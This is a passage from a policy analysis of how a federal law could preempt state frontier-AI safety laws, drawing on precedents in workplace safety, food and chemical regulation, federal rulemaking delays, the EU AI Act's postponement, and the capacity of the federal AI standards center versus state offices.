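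According to the U.S. Code's *Title 29, Labor*, the Secretary of Labor could let a state with existing standards keep enforcing them until the Secretary decided on its plan, or until two years after December 29, 1970, whichever came first. Congress was more cautious about handovers from the federal government to a state. After approving a state plan, the Secretary can keep enforcing the federal standards until he or she judges that the plan works in practice, a judgment that can't be made for at least three years after approval. This overlap gives officials time to find out whether the state regulator does its job before the federal one withdraws.

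A 1976 law bars states from imposing requirements on a medical device that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. Under a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule, 21 CFR 808.1(d), the bar applies only where the agency has "specific counterpart regulations" or other specific requirements for the particular device. A general federal rule on manufacturing quality does not displace a state rule about hearing aids. The Supreme Court drew on the FDA rule in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), when it let a woman sue over a failed pacemaker lead that had reached the market without a full safety review.

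If the same test applied to frontier AI, a general federal duty to manage catastrophic risk would not displace New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports. To displace that deadline, the agency would need to issue its own reporting rule. The test would prevent most coverage gaps, but lawyers could argue for years about which federal rule corresponds to which state duty.

#### Waiting for a rule that never comes

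Companies can fairly object to waiting for a federal standard, because they cannot tell when the state laws will end. If the agency never writes the standard, they must obey those laws indefinitely. Congress dealt with this in the 1990 act for nutrition panels, the fourth group of state rules. FDA had to propose regulations within 12 months and finish them within 24. If it missed the second deadline, the proposed regulations would become final automatically. The federal duty would begin six months later. A company reading the act in 1990 could work out that the state rules should end on about May 8, 1993, the date the Institute of Medicine also gives.

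The default works only if the agency has published a proposal, since otherwise there is no text to become final. Congress also let the Secretary of Health and Human Services postpone the federal duty for up to a year to prevent economic hardship, but did not explicitly extend the state rules to match. A postponement could therefore have opened a gap if the regulations had already taken effect.

### An agency finding

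Congress could not tell in 1990 whether the federal rules were good enough to replace the states' in six areas, including misleading containers, the prominence of required information and the labelling of artificial colours. It therefore made preemption depend on a finding by FDA that its regulations adequately implemented the law. The steps were:

1. The Institute of Medicine would compare the state and federal rules.
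2. FDA would publish proposed lists of the areas where its regulations were adequate and where they were not, then final lists after public comment.
3. State rules in the adequate areas would end.
4. In the other areas, FDA would revise its regulations, and the state rules would end when the revisions took effect.

This gives the agency a lot of power, because it judges its own work. The outside study was a partial check, and FDA did once find its own rules inadequate. FDA's *Certain Misbranding Sections of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1993) concluded that its rules were adequate in five of the six areas but not on misleading containers, because the states dealt with problems with underfilled packages that FDA's regulations did not address.

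However, FDA refused to consider how well it enforced the rules. Commenters argued that rules cannot be adequate if nobody enforces them or companies ignore them. FDA answered that Congress had asked only about the regulations, and pointed out that Congress had described the new nutrition-labelling system as strong before anyone had enforced it. That is a reasonable reading of the 1990 act, but it means that an agency with no inspectors could have passed the test. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that state leaders had worried during the debate about both weak federal rules and distant enforcement. FDA's finding addressed only the first concern.

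It also displaced state rules that had no specific federal counterpart. FDA explained that a state regulation setting the common name of a food would apparently be displaced even if that food had no specific federal name, because the agency considered the whole area covered by its general principles for naming foods. Under the counterpart rule for medical devices, the state regulation would probably have survived.

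When state law ends on an agency finding, it usually stays in force if the agency does nothing. Under the 1990 act, however, if FDA did not publish its final lists within 24 months, the proposed lists would become final, and state rules would end in the areas listed as adequately covered by federal rules. This made the date easier to predict but left it unclear if the agency was late. FDA published the final lists on January 6, 1993, two months after the deadline, and said they would take effect on February 5. Read literally, the act had already made the proposed lists final on November 8, 1992, so the state rules ended 89 days before the date FDA announced. This probably did little harm because the federal rules in those areas were already in force, but in an area without them, it would have been unclear for three months which duties applied.

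An agency finding could suit frontier AI if Congress specified what the agency had to find. An agency could truthfully find that "an adequate federal framework exists" on the day it publishes a rule. A test requiring the agency to show that it had received incident reports and could investigate them would be much harder to satisfy.

### Chemicals and the federal pause

The Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress rewrote in June 2016, has the most elaborate triggers. Section 18, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, normally leaves state limits on a chemical in force until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) takes final action. If EPA restricts the chemical, conflicting state restrictions end on the effective date of the federal rule. If EPA finds that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk, state restrictions also end, and no federal restriction replaces them. Congress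 thus wrote into the statute the distinction that the Supreme Court drew in *Myrick* between a federal decision that no rule is needed, which displaces state law, and federal inaction, which does not.

Preemption also applies only to the hazards and uses that EPA covered in its final action. If EPA reviewed a solvent only as a paint remover, a state could still restrict it in dry cleaning.

The exception is the pause, which begins when EPA defines the scope of its risk evaluation for a high-priority chemical. States then lose the power to create new restrictions on the uses and risks within that scope, even though there may be no federal restriction at all. The pause ends when EPA publishes the evaluation or when its deadline expires, whichever is earlier. EPA must publish the scope within six months of starting an evaluation and finish the evaluation within three years, with a possible six-month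 extension.

Suppose EPA began an evaluation on January 1, 2027, and published the scope on July 1. States could not adopt new restrictions until January 1, 2030, or July 1, 2030, with the extension. If EPA were still working on the evaluation in 2032, states would have been free to act for about two years. Missing the deadline therefore returns power to the states, whereas under the 1990 food act it took power away from them.

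The pause does not end any existing state duty. States can continue to enforce any restriction they enacted before EPA published the scope, so a company that had to limit its use of the chemical still has to. The gap formula therefore has no date on which a state duty stops. The public does lose the chance of a new state restriction, which matters most if scientists discover a serious danger early in the review.

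States can also get a waiver from the pause. EPA must grant one if the state's concern rests on peer-reviewed science and its proposed rule would neither unduly burden interstate commerce nor make companies violate federal law. EPA must also grant one if the state had enacted a statute or proposed a rule before a cutoff date. That date is 18 months after EPA began deciding whether the chemical was a high priority, or the day EPA published the scope, whichever came first. EPA has 110 days to decide. If it misses that deadline, the waiver takes effect automatically ten days later, 120 days after the state applied, and nobody can challenge the approval in court.

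An EPA determined to refuse is a bigger obstacle, because its officials decide whether the science and commerce tests are met, and a state that disagrees must go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The cutoff date also rewards states that legislate early, before they know what the federal review will cover. But EPA can sue over an imminent hazard during the review, so the public does not depend on the states alone for protection.

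The pause also did not apply to the first ten chemicals that EPA reviewed under the new law, according to the agency's *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act*. Section 18 also exempts any state action under a law in effect on August 31, 2003, and EPA interprets this to include regulations that the state has not yet written. Two states can therefore have different powers over the same chemical because one passed its general statute earlier.

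Some of these provisions would protect the states well if an AI law included them. Section 18 preserves state requirements to report or monitor information that the federal government does not already require, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require information. A provision protecting statutes enacted before the review began would also preserve the Illinois audit requirement, even if the review began before the first audits in 2028.

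The pause itself would transfer less well to AI. A chemical's properties don't change during a three-year evaluation, so a state that waits learns more about the same risk. Frontier developers would probably release several generations of models in that time. A state might find that its definition of a critical safety incident missed a new kind of failure, and be unable to update it. To do as little damage in AI as in chemicals, the pause would have to be much shorter or let states amend their existing laws.

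### State laws that give way on their own

A state can also write its law to yield to a federal one. California, New York and Illinois have done this with clauses that let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead.

Under California's law, the duty to report incidents can change in content but never ends, so no gap opens. Until the state's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal standard for incident reports, developers owe both the state report and any federal one. The office can also designate federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary. If the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing and standards body, published suitable guidance on incident reports and the office designated it, California could enforce it against a developer that had chosen to follow it, although no federal agency could.

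If a court suspended the federal standard, the office would have to withdraw the designation, and California's 15-day deadline would apply to everyone again without a new statute. Until the withdrawal, a developer might argue that there was no federal standard to violate.

Unlike New York, California does not ask for copies of the federal reports, so it could fail to learn of incidents that it still has the power to punish. The Illinois clause can cover safety frameworks and transparency reports, but the California and New York clauses do not, so developers would have to comply with both state and federal requirements for those documents.

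These clauses fall short for companies that want one national rule because each state decides for itself whether a federal rule is equivalent. The California office may designate an equivalent standard but does not have to, and New York officials could judge the same federal rule differently. Developers might then file one report for California and two for New York. The burden would be modest for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, but it would give them a reason to ask Congress for a trigger that no state controls.

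## Delay in writing the federal rules

If Congress ends state AI laws before a federal agency has written replacement rules, the length of the gap depends on how fast the agency works. Federal agencies often take several years to write an important rule, and a statutory deadline speeds them up only a little.

### The steps of a federal rulemaking

Most important rules go through five steps, under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and later statutes and executive orders:

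1. Agency staff collect evidence, choose between options and draft the text. They also analyse its effects, for example on small businesses.
2. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews the draft if the rule is significant. It generally has 90 days.
3. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register and takes public comments, usually for 30 to 60 days.
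4. Staff read the comments, answer the important ones and revise the text. OIRA reviews it again, and the agency publishes the final rule. It normally cannot take effect for another 30 days, or 60 if it is a major rule.
5. Opponents can sue. A challenge often takes a year or more, and a court can suspend the rule in the meantime, as happened with truck brakes.

The best step-by-step timings are in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO picked 16 rules issued between January 2006 and May 2008 and asked the agencies when work on each had begun. On average, agencies took just over four years from starting work on a rule to issuing it.

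| Agency (four rules each) | Average time to final rule | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 1.3 years | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Department of Transportation | 3.3 years | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| EPA | 5.5 years | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| FDA | 7.0 years | 0.9 | 13.9 |

Agencies spent about 32 months on a rule before proposing it and about 20 months after. The public sees little of the work before a proposal, so an agency can be years behind before outsiders notice. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all rules, and two very slow FDA rules raise the average. The median for the whole process was about 3.4 years.

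The SEC was much faster than the others, and at the time it did not have to send its rules to OIRA. That advantage has probably shrunk, because President Trump extended White House review to independent agencies in February 2025. The review typically lasts 60 days but can take 120 or more, according to the Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says*.

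Other studies give shorter times. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a finding by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen that economically significant rules take about 2.5 years from their first listing in the government's regulatory agenda. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* reports that rules took 4.4 years when they began with an advance notice, an extra round of comments before the proposal. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* puts the median rulemaking at 13 months and concludes that slowness is a problem at particular agencies. But that median covers both routine and significant rules, including some that agencies issued with no waiting period.

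Frontier AI rules would be more like the slow cases because they would be new, technically difficult and important to companies that can afford to fight them. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rules took a decade from proposal to completion, which Cato attributes partly to the industry opposition the agency expects.

### Missed deadlines

Congress often sets deadlines to speed agencies up. Gersen and O'Connell found in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) that deadlines do make agencies act faster, but that the effect is "modest." Agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines, according to Mastrodimos (2023). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports a similar record in *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines*. Some required rules never appear, as Bertelli and Doherty point out in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* (2019).

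The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, is the best-documented case because the law firm Davis Polk tracked the nearly 400 rules the act required. The table combines the firm's reports for the act's second, third and sixth anniversaries (*Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report*, 2012; *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report*, 2013; *Dodd-Frank Progress Report*, 2016).

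| Date of count | Deadlines passed | Final rule issued | Still no final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 221 | 85 | 136 (61.5%) |
| July 2013 | 279 | 107 | 172 (61.6%) |
| July 2016 | 271 | 210 | 61 (22.5%) |

The firm counted a deadline as missed only while the rule was unfinished, as InvestmentNews' *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011) explains, so a rule that came out three years late left the "missed" column. The last row therefore does not mean that agencies met 77.5 percent of their deadlines. The table shows how many federal duties were not yet in place on each date, which is what matters for a regulatory gap. Six years after the act, more than a fifth of the rules whose deadlines had passed were unfinished, and agencies had not published proposals for 32 of them.

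An AI statute would need far fewer rules, so its agency would not face the same backlog, but agencies with less to do also miss deadlines. The R Street Institute's *Federal agency compliance with congressional regulatory deadlines* reports that Public Citizen examined 159 regulations with statutory deadlines in 2011 and found that agencies had missed the deadline for 78 percent of them.

### Why courts seldom force a late agency to act

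Even if Congress sets no deadline, agencies must act "within a reasonable time," as the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains, and a court can order them to do so. Most courts decide whether a delay is unreasonable by weighing six factors from *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC* (1984), usually shortened to TRAC:

1. The agency's pace must follow a "rule of reason."
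2. If Congress set a timetable, it can show what pace is reasonable.
3. Delay is harder to excuse when it endangers health than when it only costs money.
4. The court considers what other work the agency would have to put off.
5. The court considers what the delay costs the people affected.
6. The agency can lose even if it acted in good faith.

Under this test, a missed deadline counts against the agency but does not settle the case. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), a drug company complained that FDA was taking far longer than the 180 days the statute allowed for decisions on generic drugs. The court agreed that FDA was breaking the law but refused to order a decision, because moving Barr's applications to the front of the queue would only delay other companies' applications. Some courts are stricter. The Tenth Circuit held in *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999) that judges must compel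 an agency to act when it has missed a firm statutory deadline.

The third factor would help someone suing over a late frontier AI rule, and an agency with only one such rule to write could not cite a backlog. Finding someone who can sue is the harder problem. A plaintiff in federal court needs a concrete injury, and few people can show one from the absence of a reporting rule. Developers might have standing but would rarely want the rule. Atherley notes in R Street's study that Congress is often the only party harmed by a missed deadline, and in practice it cannot sue.

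Winning a lawsuit over a delayed rule can also take years. Public Citizen asked OSHA in 1993 for a stricter limit on hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer. A court found the delay unreasonable in December 2002, and OSHA issued the rule in February 2006. However, agencies usually meet deadlines set by a court. R Street puts the compliance rate at almost 80 percent.

### Whether an AI rule could be ready in 180 days

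Suppose Congress gave an agency 180 days to write a rule on incident reports. Two White House reviews, which typically take 60 days each, and a 60-day comment period would use up all 180 days, leaving no time to draft the rule or read the comments. The rule would then need at least another 30 days to take effect. Of the 16 rules GAO reviewed, the fastest took eight months from start to finish, and only two took less than a year.

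The agency could save time by issuing an interim final rule, which binds companies first and takes comments afterwards. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies with deadlines use this route more often, and that many courts excuse the skipped steps. In a second study, also titled *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), GAO found that agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without first publishing a proposal. But some courts strike down such rules, and developers would lose the chance to point out errors before the duty began. Congress could remove most of the legal risk by authorising an interim rule in the statute.

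A change of president could delay the rules further. GAO notes that when the White House changes party, the new administration typically asks agencies to delay recent rules so that it can reconsider them. If an agency began a rule in March 2027 and finished it in two years, the rule would come out after the next president takes office on January 20, 2029. At the average speed in GAO's sample, it would come out in mid-2031.

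A 180-day deadline is realistic mainly when the agency can copy an existing text. For a new rule that requires public comment first, it is better to plan on two to four years. Congress could set the shorter deadline to put pressure on the agency, but it should not tie the end of state law to that deadline.

### Calorie counts on menus

New York City began requiring chain restaurants to post calories in 2008, and other cities and states followed. Restaurant chains wanted one national rule, and Congress included one in the Affordable Care Act, signed on March 23, 2010. The labeling requirement covers chains with at least 20 locations. The act also bars state and local governments from imposing nutrition labeling rules on those chains unless the rules are identical to the federal ones.

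Congress gave FDA a year to propose regulations but set no deadline for finishing them. FDA published the proposal on April 6, 2011, two weeks late, but did not issue the final rule until December 1, 2014. One reason was a dispute over whether the rule should cover supermarkets, convenience stores and cinemas as well as restaurants.

The companies were supposed to comply by December 1, 2015. FDA postponed that date by a year, and then Congress barred the agency from spending money on enforcement until a year after it had published further guidance, which moved the date to May 5, 2017. The day before that deadline, FDA postponed it again, to May 7, 2018. Federal calorie labels took 2,967 days, or about eight years, to arrive. Postponements after the rule was finished account for 888 of those days.

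New York City had rewritten its own rule to match the federal one, extending it to convenience stores and supermarkets. After the last postponement, the city announced that it would enforce its new rule anyway, beginning on May 22, 2017, with fines from August 21. Trade groups for restaurants, convenience stores and supermarkets sued in July. In August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting them.

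The dispute was over whether a compliance date is part of a requirement. The city's rule looked identical to FDA's because it required the same information. The industry and the federal government argued that a rule companies must obey in 2017 differs from one they must obey in 2018. The city had a reasonable reply, since the federal rule was legally in effect and FDA had postponed only compliance. No court decided the point, because the city agreed on August 25 to wait until May 2018.

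Most large restaurant chains in the city were already posting calories, so the delay mattered mainly for convenience stores and supermarkets. It is more worrying as a precedent for a federal AI law that lets states enforce duties identical to the federal ones. If the federal agency can postpone its compliance date, it may also be able to postpone state enforcement. Drafters could prevent this by letting states enforce identical duties before the federal compliance date.

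### The European Union's postponed AI rules

The European Union (EU) has already had to postpone its AI Act because the supporting rules were late. The Act came into force on August 1, 2024, with duties that begin in stages. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or control safety functions in machines. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records and assess whether the system complies before selling it.

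The act states these duties in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards from two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies with the act. Without the standards, it would have to work out for itself what level of accuracy or human oversight is adequate. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the act.

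The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on November 19, tied the start of the high-risk duties to the Commission's confirmation that standards and other support were available, with fixed dates as a backstop. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties* (2025) that national governments objected to the lack of clear criteria and predictability. Some asked what would happen if the standards and support were still not ready under the new timeline.

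The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), kept the fixed dates and dropped the finding. It moved the start of duties for AI systems in listed uses, such as hiring, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The EU published the law on July 24, 2026, nine days before the first of these duties were due to start. The law did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which started in August 2025, so the delay matters more for companies that sell AI hiring software than for frontier developers.

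The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that providers may still be waiting for the standards when the new dates arrive. Fixed dates can also slip more than once. Sylvester notes in *Compelling Compliance* (2024) that the REAL ID Act of 2005 gave Americans three years to get new identity documents for boarding aircraft. US airports did not begin enforcing it until May 2025.

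The EU delay will have lasting effects, because systems on the market before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that puts its first unit on the market in November 2027 can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk requirements, which the system would have had to meet under the original date. A federal AI law that covered only models released after its compliance date would have the same effect, and each month of delay would add models to the exempt group.

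#### What the delay means for national rules

EU countries have little room to fill the gap themselves. According to *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, the act takes over nearly the whole policy area of AI systems but imposes duties on only a fraction of them. A government might argue that it can regulate high-risk systems until the EU duties begin, but it would risk a legal challenge from the Commission.

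Italy's experience suggests that governments will be cautious. Its national AI law came into force on October 10, 2025, well before the EU's high-risk duties. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes it as an attempt to anticipate the EU's requirements while keeping some national autonomy. But the law forbids obligations beyond those in the AI Act, a limit that Baker Botts' *Italy's AI Law* traces to the Commission's review of the draft. Data protection, discrimination and product safety laws still apply during the delay, but they do not require the AI Act's specific checks.

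The EU was more careful with machinery. The 2026 law moves AI in machines from the AI Act's main regime to separate machinery legislation, and requires the Commission to write equivalent safety requirements that apply by August 2, 2028. The lawmakers said they wanted "to avoid a legal gap." They also let manufacturers use the AI Act's standards until machinery has its own. However, the law sets no fallback rule if the Commission is late.

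### Four ways to draft around the delay

#### Self-executing duties

Self-executing duties let CAN-SPAM avoid a gap in time, but such duties do little if the only agency that can enforce them chooses to wait. In the menu-labeling law, Congress wrote the main requirement, calories next to each item, into the statute itself. In August 2010, FDA acknowledged in draft guidance that parts of the law already bound restaurants, but it said it would hold off on enforcement. It withdrew the guidance in January 2011 and decided to finish the rule before enforcing the law.

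Incident reporting for frontier AI is a good candidate for a federal duty that can begin before an agency writes detailed rules. California's SB 53 already works this way because the statute itself defines the incidents and sets the deadline. Congress could do the same and let state attorneys general enforce the federal duty as well. The drawback is that Congress would have to amend the statute if its definitions became outdated, unless it also gave an agency power to revise them.

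#### Hammer clauses

A hammer clause imposes a strict default if an agency misses a deadline. Congress used several in the 1984 amendments to the main hazardous waste law. The amendments required EPA to set treatment standards for groups of waste on a schedule that ended on May 8, 1990. Any listed waste that still had no standard by that date could no longer go into landfills or other land disposal.

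Companies normally gain from a late rule, but here a late rule would have left them with nowhere to put their waste, so they had a reason to press EPA to finish. EPA met the schedule's main deadlines or missed them by only days. For two groups of waste, Congress had set a milder default that still allowed some disposal, and EPA left many of those wastes without standards until the final deadline.

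The same law set at least 44 deadlines for EPA, many of them without a hammer. One of these required rules for hazardous waste tanks by March 1985. EPA missed it, partly because the White House budget office held up the draft, and a court set a new date in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986). The tank and landfill rules differed in other ways, so the hammer may not explain the whole difference.

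A statutory hammer, a default that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline, works only if companies believe Congress will let it take effect. Congress could ban the release of new frontier models until the agency finishes its rule, but it would probably suspend the ban under pressure, just as it blocked spending on menu labels. Applying the 72-hour reporting deadline nationwide would be a more credible default. It would be easy to impose because developers will have to meet that deadline in New York and Illinois anyway, but for the same reason it would give them little incentive to hurry the agency.

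#### Adopting existing standards at the start

Congress wanted workplace safety rules quickly, so section 6(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 required the Labor Department to adopt existing federal standards and the voluntary standards of private bodies. For two years, the department could do this without taking public comments. The act took effect on April 28, 1971, and OSHA published its first large set of standards 31 days later, on May 29. By Public Citizen's count, OSHA has since taken an average of 12.5 years to issue an economically significant rule.

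The vehicle safety act of 1966 required the government to issue the first federal standards by January 31, 1967, 144 days after the president signed the act, and to base them on existing standards. The agency issued 20 standards on time, which is the best evidence that an agency can meet a 180-day deadline.

OSHA adopted its first standards quickly, which caused problems. Some of the standards were trivial, including rules on the shape of toilet seats, and in 1978 the agency revoked more than 900 provisions. Others have lasted too long, including most of OSHA's exposure limits for toxic substances, which still date from the first package because a court struck down the agency's 1989 attempt to update them.

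The method also needs good standards to copy. Frontier AI is covered by general risk-management guidance and the developers' own safety frameworks, but there is no established technical test for whether a model is dangerous. The EU's experience suggests that standards bodies would take years to write one. For reporting and transparency, the state laws are the best existing texts to copy.

#### Turning a state standard into federal law

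The Consumer Product Safety Commission began work on a fire safety rule for upholstered furniture in 1994 and still had not finished it in 2020. California already had a standard, Technical Bulletin 117-2013, which tests whether a smouldering cigarette will set the materials alight. In a law signed on December 27, 2020, Congress made the California standard a federal one, effective 180 days later.

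California's fire safety standard for furniture took effect nationwide on June 25, 2021. Congress displaced other state rules on the same fire risk but expressly preserved California's, so furniture sold in California was never without a standard. Manufacturers had little reason to object, since many already built to the California test. Congress put a national standard in place in six months, after the commission had failed to do so in 26 years.

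Congress could enact a state's reporting and transparency provisions as federal duties and keep the state versions in force until the federal ones began. This method would suit the state AI laws unusually well, because frontier developers already comply with California's and the three statutes share most of their definitions. Congress would have to copy the text as of a particular date, since letting a state's future amendments change federal law automatically would raise constitutional objections. A federal agency would therefore need the power to update the copy.

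Congress would also have to choose which state to copy. California's law sets a longer reporting deadline than New York's. Copying Illinois would keep the shorter deadline and add independent audits, but no developer has yet had to complete one, and much of the advantage of copying a state's requirement is that it has already been tested.

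## Whether the federal agency is ready to take over

Copying California's statute into federal law could create a national reporting duty within months, but federal officials would still have to receive, understand and act on the reports. The House draft that would preempt state laws for three years gives that job to CAISI.

An agency's capacity has five parts:

1. Legal authority: the power to demand something from a company and penalise a refusal.
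2. Money: a budget that matches the work and arrives on time.
3. Expert staff: people who can judge what a company tells them.
4. Access to information: a right to see models, records and incident reports.
5. Willingness to enforce: leaders who will use these powers against a company that resists.

An agency that lacks any of these can leave a capacity gap, although some duties need much less capacity than others. To handle incident reports, an agency needs a secure channel, someone on call at all hours and a few people who can recognise a serious incident. To license auditors and judge their work, it also needs detailed rules, lawyers, and engineers who know about as much as the auditors.

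### CAISI and the Commerce Department

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it a "pro-innovation" purpose (Commerce Department, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the bills in Congress still use the name CAISI.

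CAISI has no power over companies. It tests models under voluntary agreements and helps industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. No statute created it, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, so a Commerce Secretary could dissolve it. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would protect the office, but companies could still ignore it.

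#### Money

The figures below come from the budget request, the bills, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that estimated the cost of the tasks the administration has given CAISI.

| Annual funding for CAISI | Amount |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for fiscal year 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| The same, with half of a two-year loan | About $15 million |
| Most that the House committee's bill could authorise | $20 million |
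| IFP's estimate for a limited version of its tasks | $26 million |
| President's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for all its tasks | $84 million |
| Authorised in the House draft | $100 million |

The $100 million is only permission to spend, since Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The House committee's bill authorizes only $20 million because a House rule keeps such bills under a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

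CAISI's budget may have shrunk since the summer, because the loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and the latter ended on September 30. Congress has not settled funding for 2027, and the current stopgap expires on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's, probably because it includes the loan in CAISI's budget.

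Even the larger sums would fund a laboratory rather than a regulator. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $16 million on top of an $11 million base, for testing models and publishing the results. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give a total of $28 million, apparently including an inflation adjustment. The 34 new positions include research scientists, evaluation specialists and two experts in offensive hacking, but no lawyers, investigators or auditors. IFP's $84 million doesn't cover a regulator's work either, so a CAISI that also licensed auditors and enforced reporting duties would need more.

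#### Staff and access

NIST has 93 positions for all its AI work in 2026, and CAISI is only part of that. Transformer reports that CAISI's staff are nonetheless among the strongest technical people in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. The British institute has more than three times as many staff.

Most of the scientists in the budget request would earn between $143,913 and $169,279. Federal pay tops out at around $250,000, which the America First Policy Institute calls a fraction of what private industry offers. The House draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would let the Commerce Secretary set pay up to the vice president's salary and skip the usual hiring rules. That would help, but the section creating the center would expire after three years, and few people would leave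 a good job for a center that might close that soon.

The British institute also seems to get more out of its access than CAISI does, though it has no regulatory powers. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none that CAISI found. A federal reporting duty would give CAISI information that it cannot demand now.

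The draft might make some of that information hard to use. When a company gives CAISI information under the section on CAISI's duties, no level of government may use it to regulate that company. The ban makes sense for voluntary testing, because companies would otherwise share little. But the same section covers the review of audit results, so a developer could argue that CAISI may not act on an unfavorable audit, even though another clause requires it to refer problems to the Attorney General.

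#### Willingness

CAISI has had no permanent director since July. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration plans to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November staff were already reporting informally to the White House.

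In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about reports of this order on June 26 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). CAISI's website still lists one assessment of a Chinese model released that month. Under the budget request, CAISI would publish eight evaluations in 2027 if Congress provides the extra money and four if it does not.

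Some evidence points the other way. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could use more resources (quoted in FedScoop, 2026). Some people argue that working closer to the president could bring the office more influence and money. The June export controls on Anthropic show that the administration will act firmly when alarmed. CAISI tested the model days before that decision, but its findings seem to have had little influence.

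### The state offices

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports. It already runs a 24-hour warning center that takes calls about chemical spills, and it houses the state's cybersecurity center. The office must review the developers' reports and, from 2027, publish an anonymised summary every year. It doesn't test frontier models and cannot order a company to change one.

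New York put its AI office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Since 2017 the department has required the firms it regulates to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, the same deadline frontier developers will face, and it has fined firms for breaking its cybersecurity rules. The department can bill large developers, so the office does not depend entirely on the state budget, but it will have to recruit from the same small group of experts as CAISI.

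The states are probably better prepared than CAISI to handle incident reports. They have the legal authority, experience with similar reporting systems, and attorneys general who can sue. CAISI, however, is far better at judging whether a model is dangerous. In the short term, the best arrangement might be for states to collect the reports and for CAISI to help them understand the technical ones.

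### The argument for a federal audit regime

Bullock thinks only the federal government can run a good audit regime, and uses the Illinois act to explain why. The act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," but none exist for frontier AI, and the act gives no agency clear power to write them. Developers also choose and pay their auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient, until little except the fear of lawsuits stops a developer from hiring one that approves everything.

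The House draft would have CAISI write rules on auditors' qualifications, conflicts of interest and minimum standards, and let it revoke licenses. Federal agencies have decades of experience with this sort of rulemaking. Bullock adds that expertise takes a long time to build, so Congress should start before a crisis forces it to regulate in a hurry.

The argument about Illinois is convincing. The state might write better rules if its legislature allowed it, but it would struggle to supervise technical audits of companies based in California. The weak point, as Bullock acknowledges, is that the Commerce Department might not treat the work as a priority. Lutnick has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety, and has not publicly changed his views as some other cabinet members have. Bullock still thinks the statute is worth passing, because a later crisis could create the will to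 use it.

That is a good reason to create federal powers early, but not to end state duties on the same day, because the replacement would at first be CAISI as it is now. Congress could give CAISI several years to build its audit regime while the states continue to enforce their own laws.

### What happened when a federal regulator displaced state lending laws

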